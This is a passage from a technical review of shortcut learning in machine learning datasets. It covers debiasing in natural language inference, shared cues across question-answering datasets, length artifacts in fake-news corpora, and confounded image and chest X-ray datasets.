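The 100 hypotheses with "never" show why it works. Suppose the main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third. Each contradiction pushes the model's score for contradiction up by 1 − p, and each other example pushes it down by p, where p is the predicted probability of contradiction. In ordinary training p is 1/3, so the 80 contradictions push the score up by 53.3 in total, the other 20 examples push it down by 6.7, and the model learns to associate "never" with contradiction.

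A product of experts combines the main model's predictions with those of a biased classifier that has already learned the cue. If 80 of 100 examples with the cue share a label, the combined probability of that label is 0.8 from the start. The 80 examples push it up by 80 × 0.2 = 16, and the other 20 push it down by 20 × 0.8 = 16. These cancel out, so training does not push the main model to learn the cue. When the biased classifier gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, the main model trains as usual.

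Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI in this way and tested it on 12 targets. Accuracy fell by 0.8 and 0.5 points on the two MultiNLI sets and rose on the other ten targets. This fits the idea that SNLI's shortcuts help on MultiNLI and hurt accuracy on the others. However, the researchers again tuned the strength of debiasing on each target's development data, and eight of the ten gains were below one point. The gain was 0.8 points on JOCI and 0.2 points on SICK, or about 11 of SICK's 4,927 test pairs.

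The largest gain was on SciTail, where the score rose from 67.6% to 71.4%. Always giving the most frequent answer would score only 60.0%, so that alone cannot explain the gain. But InferSent lost about a point on SciTail with the same technique, so the benefit may depend on the model.

Debiasing also works only against the cues the biased classifier uses. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. Such a model would label "The man hit a dog" as entailing "The dog hit a man". An ordinary BERT model trained on MultiNLI scored 61.9% on HANS. Debiasing against overlap raised the score to 66.3%, but debiasing against hypothesis-only cues left it at 60.4%. If a target score does not change after debiasing, the model may therefore have been relying on a different shortcut.

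They also break down their HANS results by label, unlike those for SICK and JOCI. A related method, which gives less weight to examples that the biased classifier gets right, raised accuracy on pairs that are not entailed by 17 to 30 points across the three types of pair in HANS. It lowered accuracy on entailed pairs by 5 to 12 points. The model answered "entailment" less often, which helped more than it hurt on this test but would not on every dataset.

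### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent NLI papers on debiasing never test whether the benefit carries over to an independently built dataset. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained models on SNLI and left MultiNLI to future work. The models were tested on SNLI and on sets of 200 to 500 examples constructed for the paper to probe particular skills, such as handling negation. With debiasing, accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of answers that agreed with a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The paper reports gains of 1.6% to 3.3% on the constructed sets.

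The paper gives less weight to an example when the hypothesis-only classifier is confident, whether or not the classifier is right. Despite the paper's title, the method does not multiply the predictions of two models. In the "never" example, the classifier is equally confident about all 100 hypotheses, so they all get the same weight, and contradictions still make up 80% of the total. The method reduces the cue's influence without balancing the cue across the labels. The paper also gives two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only classifier, 57.7% and 45.8%, and describes its comparison of debiasing strengths as simulated.

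Román Jaimes used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to create combinations of cue and label that were missing from the data, which weights cannot do. The model rewrote the premises of SNLI examples that contain common give-away phrases so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for instance, it rewrote a premise about two boys on a trampoline to place them indoors. Two language models had to approve each new example. In the resulting test set, examples with "nobody is" are labeled contradiction only half the time.

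Román Jaimes then continued training a small language model, ELECTRA-Small, on these pairs mixed with ordinary SNLI examples. The model got both the original and rewritten versions right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%, and its accuracy on SNLI fell by only one point, to 88.4%. Training on the new pairs without the ordinary examples lowered SNLI accuracy by five points. The improvement on paired examples is good evidence that the model came to use the premise more. But the same procedure made the new training and test examples, so the model could also have learned how GPT-5-mini edits a premise. SICK or ANLI would be a better test, but the paper uses neither.

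*C2PO* (2025) debiases large language models and evaluates their NLI performance on MultiNLI and HANS. The makers of HANS built it differently from the training data, but they designed it to make one known shortcut fail. A better score on HANS shows that a model relies less on that shortcut, but it doesn't show that removing the shortcut helps on datasets in general.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, did test on other NLI datasets. Their method does not require anyone to name the shortcut. A very small language model is trained first, and the examples it gets wrong are taken to be those that go against the dataset's shortcuts. Whenever the main model trains on one of the remaining examples, the method mixes in the internal representation of a wrongly answered example with the same label:

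z = (1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′)

Here f(x) is the representation of the current example, f(x′) is the representation of the wrongly answered example, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5.

A BERT model trained on MultiNLI averaged 68.7% on three targets: mismatched MultiNLI, SNLI and SICK. The new method raised this to 71.5%, while three older methods reached 68.9% to 70.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that MultiNLI's hypothesis-only cues were predictive on all three targets, so removing misleading cues of that kind cannot explain the gain. Less reliance on word overlap or some general improvement in training might explain it. The paper gives only the average, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from SICK, the only target that people did not write on request.

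Korakakis and colleagues also tried to delete the shortcut from the data by removing every MultiNLI training example that had either high word overlap and an entailment label or a negated hypothesis and a contradiction label. An ordinary BERT model trained on the remaining examples scored 58.9% on MultiNLI, down from 84.9%, and 54.3% on HANS, down from 62.4%. The deletion probably reversed the cues instead of removing them, since every remaining pair with high overlap was labelled neutral or contradiction.

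Debiased models can still represent the shortcut internally. A simple classifier trained to detect high word overlap from a model's representations of sentence pairs was right 86.9% of the time for an ordinary model. It was right 93.2% of the time for a model trained with a product of experts, even though that model did better on HANS (69.7%, compared with 62.4%). The product of experts had reduced the model's reliance on overlap without removing the information, so later training on a dataset where overlap predicts the label could bring the shortcut back.

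## Shared shortcuts in question answering

Studies have directly measured how much models trained on different question-answering datasets depend on the same specific cues. They use extractive question answering, in which a model must mark the words in a passage that answer a question.

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes the two usual scores, exact match and F1. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is the same as the annotated one, ignoring articles and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the annotated answer is "New York" and the model selects "New York City", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.8.

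### How the questions were written

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had crowd workers read a Wikipedia paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight the answers. People tend to reuse the words of a passage in front of them, so the researchers asked workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. These measures only partly worked. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, labelled 1,000 SQuAD questions by hand and judged that a keyword search could answer 39.8% of them.

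For NewsQA, the question writers saw only the headline and summary of a CNN article, and other workers looked for the answers in the full text. Keyword search was enough to answer 32.7% of a sample of these questions. Hiding the full article from the question writers may have reduced keyword matching only modestly because a summary already shares much of its article's wording.

The questions in NaturalQuestions are real Google searches, and annotators marked the answers in a Wikipedia page. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected 95,000 questions with answers from trivia websites and then searched for documents to go with them. It assumes that a retrieved document containing the answer string answers the question. A manual check found enough evidence to answer 79.7% of questions with Wikipedia documents and 75.4% of those with web pages. *SearchQA* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues,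 2017) similarly matched clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with about 50 Google snippets each, and kept only answers of up to three words.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues introduced AdversarialQA in *Beat the AI* (2020). Workers wrote questions about SQuAD passages while a model trained on SQuAD tried to answer them, and only questions it got wrong entered the dataset. The researchers did this with three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions with each.

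The passage lengths below are from Fisch and colleagues' versions of the datasets, which cut every passage off at 800 tokens.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | What the writers saw | Average passage length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | crowd workers | the passage | 137 |
| AdversarialQA | crowd workers trying to fool a model | the passage | SQuAD passages |
| NewsQA | crowd workers | headline and summary | 599 |
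| NaturalQuestions | Google searches | nothing | 153 |
| TriviaQA | trivia websites | nothing | 784 |
| SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* | nothing | 749 |

Questions written without the passage can still share many words with it if the passage was retrieved by a search engine, because search engines favor pages that contain the words of the query.

Retrieved snippets can also reveal the answer. Dunn and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the question and picks the most distinctive word in the snippets, one that is frequent there but rare elsewhere. On questions with one-word answers, its first choice was correct 12.7% of the time, and its top five words included the answer 49.0% of the time. A trained neural network that also used the question reached 41.3% and 65.1%.

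### The main shortcuts

One SQuAD passage lists the main forms of precipitation as "drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail". A crowdworker wrote the question "What is another main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail?" The answer, "graupel", appears in the passage between "snow" and "hail", which are both in the question. A model can find it by choosing a word that is not in the question but is next to words that are, without understanding "another" or "besides".

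Mikula and colleagues wrote programs to measure seven such cues. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, used the same software and concentrated on five:

- **Word distance:** the answer is close to a word from the question. The split that Mikula and colleagues chose for this cue, at seven words, leaves only 16% of SQuAD's validation questions in the group where models do worse.
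- **Word overlap:** the question and the passage have many words in common.
- **Keyword match:** the question and the answer are similar in wording, with rare words counting most.
- **Entity type:** the passage contains a name of the kind the question asks for, such as a person's name for "who".
- **Answer length:** the answer is only a few words long.

These cues can also lead a model to the wrong answer. One SQuAD question, "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?", is about a sentence that begins "Students thronged to Wittenberg". A model that looks for a person's name would answer "Luther" instead of "students".

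Another of the seven cues is the answer's position, since SQuAD's answers tend to come early in the passage. Dataset builders can reduce one cue and leave another in place. *HeQ* (2025) presents a Hebrew dataset whose questions overlap less with their passages than SQuAD's do, but whose answers have roughly the same distribution across the passage as SQuAD's.

### Models trained on other datasets

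*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that BERT models trained on five datasets did not generalise well beyond cues such as the overlap between question and passage. Mikula and colleagues measured how much models depend on individual cues. They trained separate RoBERTa-Large models on SQuAD, AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. For each cue, they tested every model on SQuAD questions where the cue helps and on those where it doesn't.

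The model learned each of its SQuAD shortcuts from at least one of the other datasets too. For all of these shortcuts, the gap was larger after training on TriviaQA than after training on SQuAD. Training on AdversarialQA was the only alternative that reduced the model's reliance on every cue for which the SQuAD-trained model had a larger gap than human annotators.

Štefánik and colleagues extended the comparison to NewsQA and SearchQA. They report the relative drop in exact-match accuracy when a shortcut does not work, so a fall from 90% to 81% counts as 10%. The average drops for RoBERTa-Large, by training dataset, were:

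| Training dataset | Average relative drop (%) |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 3.1 |
| SQuAD | 3.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.2 |
| TriviaQA | 15.3 |
| SearchQA | 16.2 |

The differences among the four lowest values are too small to interpret. The paper's detailed results even give RoBERTa-Large trained on SQuAD an average of 3.9%, not 3.2%. The drops for TriviaQA and SearchQA are about five times as large as SQuAD's and do need an explanation.

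Answer length probably accounts for much of the difference. Mikula and colleagues divided SQuAD's answers at a length of four words. SearchQA has no answers longer than three words, so a model trained on it has not been trained on any answers from the longer, harder group. TriviaQA's answers are probably mostly short too, since about 93% are titles of Wikipedia articles. If a model lost 65% of its accuracy on long answers and only 4% on each of the other four cues, its average drop would be 16.2%, the same as SearchQA's.

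The drop for each cue would show how far this explanation holds. The explanation cannot fully account for TriviaQA, because Mikula and colleagues found that training on TriviaQA also strengthened the other shortcuts.

Answer length is also the only cue for which human annotators showed a considerable gap. In Štefánik and colleagues' results for ten models trained on SQuAD, it accounts for between 42% and 65% of each model's total drop, so the study's averages mix reliance on shortcuts with natural difficulty.

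Both studies tested only for known cues, and only on SQuAD questions, so a shortcut that works on TriviaQA but not on SQuAD would not appear in the results. The low figure for AdversarialQA shows that the model relies little on these cues, but it might rely on others.

The models are also small by current standards. Most are encoders, which build a representation of the text and must be fine-tuned to mark the answer in it. But Mikula and colleagues also tested two models that had been trained on many tasks and needed no fine-tuning. Flan-T5, which had seen SQuAD among more than 1,800 tasks, had gaps almost as small as the human annotators'. T0, whose training excluded SQuAD, was affected by the cues even more than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD. Training on many tasks therefore does not reliably remove these shortcuts, and a model can have them without having trained on SQuAD.

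### Why TriviaQA can both teach and reveal shortcuts

Models probably learn shortcuts from TriviaQA because of how Joshi and colleagues matched questions with documents. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign. A retrieved document may describe *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film without mentioning the campaign. The dataset still counts the title as the correct answer, so a model learns to match "1961" and "film" and choose the nearest title. For roughly a fifth to a quarter of the questions, the documents do not contain enough evidence, and the model has little to learn from except such cues.

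TriviaQA is a demanding test for a model trained on SQuAD. Its passages are nearly six times as long, which leaves more room for other names and dates of the right type. Joshi and colleagues found that 40% of a sample of TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia documents required information from several sentences, more than three times the share in SQuAD. Choosing the nearest plausible name therefore probably gives a wrong answer more often than it does in SQuAD.

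A dataset can teach models a shortcut and still rank them by how well they answer questions where the shortcut fails, because training and ranking depend on different examples. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to 80 of 100 questions. Training on all 100 mostly rewards the shortcut. If two models each answer 72 of the 80 shortcut questions correctly, but one gets 10 of the remaining 20 right and the other gets 4, their totals are 82 and 76. The whole difference comes from the questions where the shortcut fails.

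This account fits the results, but no one has tested it directly. Štefánik and colleagues looked at dataset size, passage length and format, and found no feature that reliably explained which datasets train more robust models.

### Which test sets favour models that rely less on shortcuts

Štefánik and colleagues compared the datasets as tests by ranking ten models trained only on SQuAD by their scores on each dataset and, separately, by how little they relied on the five shortcuts. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings agreed. Tau subtracts the number of model pairs ranked in opposite orders from the number ranked in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs, with a small correction for ties. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

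Ten models make 45 pairs. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs ranked in opposite orders, calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix.

| Test set | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 |
| SQuAD validation set | 0.70 | 6 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 20 |

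The paper gives two values each for TriviaQA (0.81 and 0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.76 and 0.78). The appendix scores reproduce the lower value in each case.

TriviaQA agrees best with the shortcut ranking, but its lead over SQuAD's own validation set depends on only two pairs of models. The shortcuts work as well on that validation set as they did in training, so a high tau does not show that relying on them lowers scores on a test set. Differences in general ability could produce the same agreement. For instance, BERT-Base relies most on the shortcuts and also has the lowest score on all four of the test sets at the top of the table. Comparing models of equal general ability that rely on shortcuts to different degrees would better test whether TriviaQA exposes this reliance.

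An ELECTRA-Large and a DeBERTa-Large model have the same accuracy on SQuAD (89.3%) and almost the same on TriviaQA (47.9% and 48.0%), but they score 35.9% and 19.1% on SearchQA. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that passage format affects scores on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, because SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those in NaturalQuestions contain references. A model trained only on SQuAD's plain paragraphs may handle these badly, whatever shortcuts it uses. Testing the same models with the markers removed would help check this.

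With only ten models, unrelated rankings would often produce a tau as large as 0.25. The low values are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

The choice of test set can change which model looks best. T5-Large ranks first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop is larger than ELECTRA-Large's (4.7% versus 3.6%). Most of this difference comes from answer length. On word distance, T5-Large has the smallest drop of all ten models. Whether it is less robust than ELECTRA-Large therefore depends on the extent to which trouble with long answers counts as reliance on a shortcut.

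### Higher scores without less reliance

Mikula and colleagues also trained BERT-Base on SQuAD with three debiasing methods, applying each to one of six cues at a time. Resampling repeats examples from the rarer of the two groups until both are the same size. LearnedMixin is a form of product of experts. Confidence regularisation trains a model to imitate an ordinary model's predictions, but with less confidence on examples that are easy for a biased model.

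The results were tested on AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. The ranges in the table are taken across the six cues, and the averages are taken across all cues and all three datasets.

| Method | Reliance on the targeted cue | Change in F1 on NaturalQuestions | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | lower for every cue | −5.6 to +1.5 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | largest average reduction, but inconsistent | −21.4 to −6.4 | −5.3 |
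| Confidence regularisation | inconsistent | +3.9 to +7.5 | +2.3 |

The method that reduced reliance on shortcuts most on average also lowered scores on other datasets most. When confidence regularisation targeted word distance, F1 on NaturalQuestions rose by 7.5 points, from 67.8 to 75.3, but the model's dependence on word distance also rose, by 1.1 points. When it targeted word overlap, average F1 on the three datasets rose by 1.5 points and dependence on word overlap rose by 0.9.

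Mikula and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the datasets share shortcuts, since relying more on shared shortcuts could raise a model's score. But a 1.1-point increase in dependence seems too small to explain a 7.5-point gain. Confidence regularisation also raised the NaturalQuestions score by at least 3.9 points whichever cue it targeted, so it probably changed something more general about the model. LearnedMixin often lowered accuracy on SQuAD too, so its losses on other datasets may partly reflect a general decline.

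Each configuration was trained only once, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The models trained directly on other datasets are better evidence of shared shortcuts. The debiasing results still show that a higher score on another dataset need not mean less reliance on the targeted cue.

### What adversarial writing changes

Bartolo and colleagues' workers wrote questions with fewer of SQuAD's cues. The longest sequence of words shared by question and passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD but 2.0 in the questions written to fool RoBERTa. The answers to these questions are also longer, averaging 3.2 words compared with 2.6 in SQuAD. If shared shortcuts help models trained on one ordinary dataset do well on another, training on adversarial questions should improve scores on other adversarial questions but might lower them on ordinary ones.

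In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions about the same pool of passages, either normally or with a bonus for fooling a model. They trained models on equal numbers of each kind of question. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on about 11,300 questions. "All attempts" is a random selection from the questions written against BERT, whether or not they fooled it.

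| Tested on | Normal questions (%) | All attempts (%) | Questions that fooled BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| NaturalQuestions | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |

Training on adversarially written questions helped on AdversarialQA and on DROP, a dataset of mainly quantitative questions also written to fool a model. On the other five datasets, training on questions that fooled BERT led to scores 6 to 10 points lower than training on normal questions. Including the questions that failed to fool BERT narrowed this gap on all five datasets and closed it on NaturalQuestions.

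Bartolo and colleagues had reported better results on ordinary datasets, but the strength of the model that workers tried to fool seems to explain much of the difference. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 82.8 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions. Training it on questions written to fool BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, gave 80.0, while questions written to fool BERT gave 75.1 and those written to fool RoBERTa gave 72.1. On NaturalQuestions, training on the BiDAF questions gave better results than training on the ordinary ones (66.9, compared with 62.8).

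The losses on ordinary datasets make sense if those datasets share shortcuts that adversarial questions lack. But people writing adversarial questions also ask about different things. In test sets of equal size, Kaushik and colleagues counted 148 "when" questions among the normal questions and 50 among those that fooled BERT. A model trained on questions that fooled BERT has fewer examples about dates to learn from, which could lower its scores on trivia and news questions even if no shortcut were involved.

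Kaushik and colleagues did not measure reliance on individual shortcuts, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A study could do so by selecting normal and adversarial questions with the same mix of question types, training a model on each set, and comparing the models' scores and their reliance on each shortcut.

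## Fake news, photographs and chest X-rays

People who build news and medical image datasets often take the examples for each label from a different source. True stories may come from one set of websites and false ones from another, or scans of sick patients from one hospital and scans of healthy patients from another. Anything that distinguishes the two sources, even article length, then predicts the label. Researchers can't tell from a lower score on a second dataset which property a model used, so the most informative studies identified the cue or changed it.

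### Article length in Urdu news

In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual pretrained language model, on each of two collections of Urdu news labelled "real" or "fake", and tested it on the other. In Ax-to-Grind, which has about 10,000 items, the fake ones average 117 words and the real ones 35. The real news came from the websites of newspapers and news channels, and the fake news from fact-checking sites and social media captions. In Notri-Fact, which has about 13,400 articles, both kinds average 160 to 170 words.

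| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | Ax-to-Grind | 92.9 |
| Ax-to-Grind, first 50 words only | Ax-to-Grind, first 50 words only | 92.2 |
| Ax-to-Grind | Notri-Fact | 50.1 |
| Notri-Fact | Notri-Fact | 95.3 |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3 |

The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 13,350 of Notri-Fact's 13,388 articles fake. This is prediction collapse, in which nearly all of a model's answers fall in one class. About half of the articles are fake, so the accuracy is 50.1%. Haroon also reports an F1 of 0.005, averaged over the two labels, but this must be a mistake. A model that always answers "fake" on balanced data has an F1 of about 0.67 for "fake" and 0 for "real", which average 0.33. The 0.005 matches the F1 for "real" alone.

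According to Haroon, the model trained on Ax-to-Grind had learned to treat long items as fake, and nearly all Notri-Fact articles are long by Ax-to-Grind's standards. Because this is true of both real and fake articles, the rule can't separate them and pushes the model towards calling them all fake. The model trained on Notri-Fact could not learn this rule, because length hardly differs between real and fake articles in that dataset, and it kept much of its accuracy on Ax-to-Grind.

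The length-controlled test is compatible with this explanation, even though cutting every Ax-to-Grind item to 50 words, in training and testing, lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. The cut leaves part of the cue in place, because an item that fills all 50 words is still more likely to be fake. More importantly, most fake items were probably short to begin with. Half of all Ax-to-Grind items have 39 tokens or fewer, and only a tenth have more than 193 (roughly 150 words). A minority of very long items must be raising the average length of fake news, so the model had to use other cues for the rest.

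The same figures may explain why the collapse was nearly total. An average Notri-Fact article is as long as the items in the longest tenth of Ax-to-Grind, nearly all of which are presumably fake, so the model would have seen hardly any real news of that length in training.

Haroon did not use Notri-Fact to test the model trained on shortened items, which would have checked the explanation directly. The collections also differ in subject, with more politics in Ax-to-Grind and more cricket and film in Notri-Fact. Length is the most likely cause of the collapse, but shortening Notri-Fact's articles to about 35 words and checking whether the answers switch to "real" would be better evidence.

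In the study's sarcasm test, a length difference did not cause a collapse. In Sarcasm Corpus V2, a set of English forum posts, sarcastic posts average 42 words and other posts 56. A model that relied on this difference would call almost any tweet sarcastic, since the tweets in the second dataset average 14 words. The model trained on the forum posts instead scored 64.0% on the tweets, against a majority baseline of 51.9%. This length difference is evidently a much weaker cue than the one in Ax-to-Grind. For training on tweets and testing on forum posts, Haroon reports both a collapse and a technical error that prevented the experiment, so that result is unusable.

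### A fake-news corpus with one publisher for the truth

Models often score above 99% on ISOT, a widely used collection of English news. Its 21,417 real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on different parts of the data to find out what such scores depend on.

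| What the classifier received | F1 for "fake" |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, no article text | 1.000 |
| Headline and article | 0.994 |
| The same, without duplicates or the Reuters name | 0.981 |
| The same, also without the 1,000 most telling words | 0.926 |

The first row is a metadata-only probe, a partial-input classifier that receives information about an article instead of its text. It is always right because real articles are filed under the subjects "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and fake ones under six other subjects. A model that reads only the articles can't use the subject field, so the probe does not explain the high scores in the second row.

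"(Reuters)" is a better candidate, since it appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. But removing it, along with thousands of duplicate articles, lowered the score by little more than one point. As in SNLI, the signal is spread over many weak cues. The classifier's strongest remaining signs of real news included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports. Its signs of fake news included "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from picture credits and links on web pages.

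Verma then trained on some subjects and tested on others. The real test articles still came from Reuters, so a model that recognised the agency's style should still have done well. The best word-based classifier did, with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.9995 on a random split. The AUC of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, fell from 1.000 to 0.965. Its F1 fell much further, from 0.999 to 0.259, because it labelled almost every article fake when only 12% of the test articles were. This drop did not show up on validation data from the training subjects, where its F1 was 0.9995.

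Verma emphasises a different measure, average precision, which summarises how many of a classifier's top-ranked answers are right as one goes down its ranking. It fell by 5 points for the word-based classifier and 13 for DistilBERT. Average precision depends on the share of fake articles, though Verma treats it as unaffected. A random ranking would score 0.46 on the original test set and only 0.12 on the new one. AUC is therefore the fairer comparison. DistilBERT also loses more than the word-based classifier on AUC, but both losses are smaller than the falls in average precision.

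The models had much lower AUCs, from 0.54 to 0.57, on LIAR, a set of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated individually. Verma calls this near chance, but with 1,267 statements the standard error is about 0.016, so the AUCs are two to four standard errors above 0.5. Something the models learned from ISOT is predictive on LIAR, but far too weakly to be useful.

This failure has at least two other possible causes. One is text length, since Verma notes that LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415. Another is labeling, since LIAR labels single claims, while ISOT labels an article fake because of its publisher, even though the article may contain many true statements. Haroon trained on ISOT and tested on WELFake, which also consists of full articles, then did the reverse, and reports accuracies of about 50% both times. Haroon attributes this partly to the publishers'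 styles but did not test the effect of removing them.

### Photographs of cars

Torralba and Efros (2011) complained in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that almost no one in image recognition trained on one dataset and tested on another. They did this with six datasets. The table gives average precision for finding the pictures that contain a car. Each test used 50 pictures with cars and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would score about 5%.

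| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 |

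Classifiers averaged 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. Differences in difficulty can't explain this drop, because each dataset counts equally as a test set in both averages. They can, however, make it misleading to compare one classifier's scores across datasets. The classifier trained on PASCAL scored well below the one trained on ImageNet when both were tested on ImageNet (43.9% against 57.4%), even though it scored higher there than on PASCAL itself (35.2%).

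A drop of this kind may come from missing training examples rather than a shortcut. Torralba and Efros found that Caltech-101 favours cars seen from the side, ImageNet has many racing cars, and PASCAL has cars from unusual angles. A classifier trained only on side views may miss a car facing the camera, even if it has learned exactly what the side of a car looks like and relies on nothing but the car.

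Their experiment with images that contain no cars comes closer to identifying a shortcut. They trained a car detector on each dataset and tested it on that dataset's own cars, first with car-free images from the same dataset and then with car-free images from all six. Average precision fell from 67.6% to 53.8% on SUN09, from 62.4% to 51.3% on LabelMe, and from 56.3% to 47.1% on PASCAL. It did not fall on ImageNet, which has more varied backgrounds. The three detectors that got worse had apparently learned, in part, to separate cars from the backgrounds in their own training data.

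Torralba and Efros describe how the same problem could produce a shortcut for boats. Photographs of boats nearly always include water. Unless the dataset also has many pictures of rivers and lakes without boats, a classifier can use the water to predict "boat".

### Recognising which dataset a picture came from

The same paper introduced a game called "Name That Dataset". Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets, then tested whether it could identify which dataset new pictures came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When the pictures showed only cars cut out of their surroundings, from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

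Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern neural networks and much larger collections. People use these collections to pretrain general image models, which may pass on the collections' biases. With a million training pictures from each of three collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, a network identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty volunteers, who could look at as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

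Liu and He ruled out two simple explanations. The network had not just memorised its training pictures, since networks trained to distinguish three random samples of YFCC did no better than chance on new pictures. It also did not depend only on traces of file compression, because it still scored 68.4% when Liu and He reduced every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. The volunteers mentioned white backgrounds and product shots as typical of DataComp, and people and scenery as typical of YFCC, but what the network used remains largely unknown.

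A recognisable signature of this kind becomes a shortcut only if it helps predict the label. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and all the scans from the first hospital but none from the second have a small letter in the corner. If 30% of the patients at each hospital have the disease, the letter appears on half of the sick patients' scans and half of the healthy patients' scans. The letter identifies the hospital perfectly, but its AUC for the disease is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

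If 90% of the patients at the first hospital and 10% at the second have the disease, the letter appears on 90% of the sick patients' scans and 10% of the others. The letter's AUC rises to 0.9, although neither hospital has changed how it takes X-rays. If every sick patient comes from the first hospital and every healthy one from the second, the AUC is 1, and a model can get perfect scores from the letter alone. At a third hospital that prints no letters, the same model would classify every patient as healthy.

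### COVID-19 detectors that read the margins

Early collections of COVID-19 X-rays came close to this extreme case. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek, Su-In Lee and colleagues at the University of Washington rebuilt the kind of model that many papers had presented as accurate, and published their results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They suspected "worst-case confounding", in which all the positive cases come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another (Allen School, 2021).

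The models did well on new images from their original dataset. The Allen School reports that their accuracy was half as high on images from a second dataset, which stood in for other hospitals. Maps of the areas that most affected the models' answers often highlighted the lungs, but also the image corners, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The models also used the patient's position as a cue.

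Changing the image is a stronger test than such maps, which are only suggestive. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes two tests of this kind. The researchers swapped the printed text between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the models' performance depended on that text. They also used image-generating networks to make negative scans resemble positive ones and vice versa, and the altered scans typically fooled the models. The second test is less specific, because a generating network may change signs of disease along with irrelevant details.

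Changing the design of the model made little difference. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. In the example of the printed letter, if the two hospitals had equal proportions of sick patients, the letter would not help a model predict disease. Balancing cases this way may not be enough in practice, because models trained on the second dataset, whose images came from a single region, also performed worse on outside data. Some cues can arise within one hospital, for instance if staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed.

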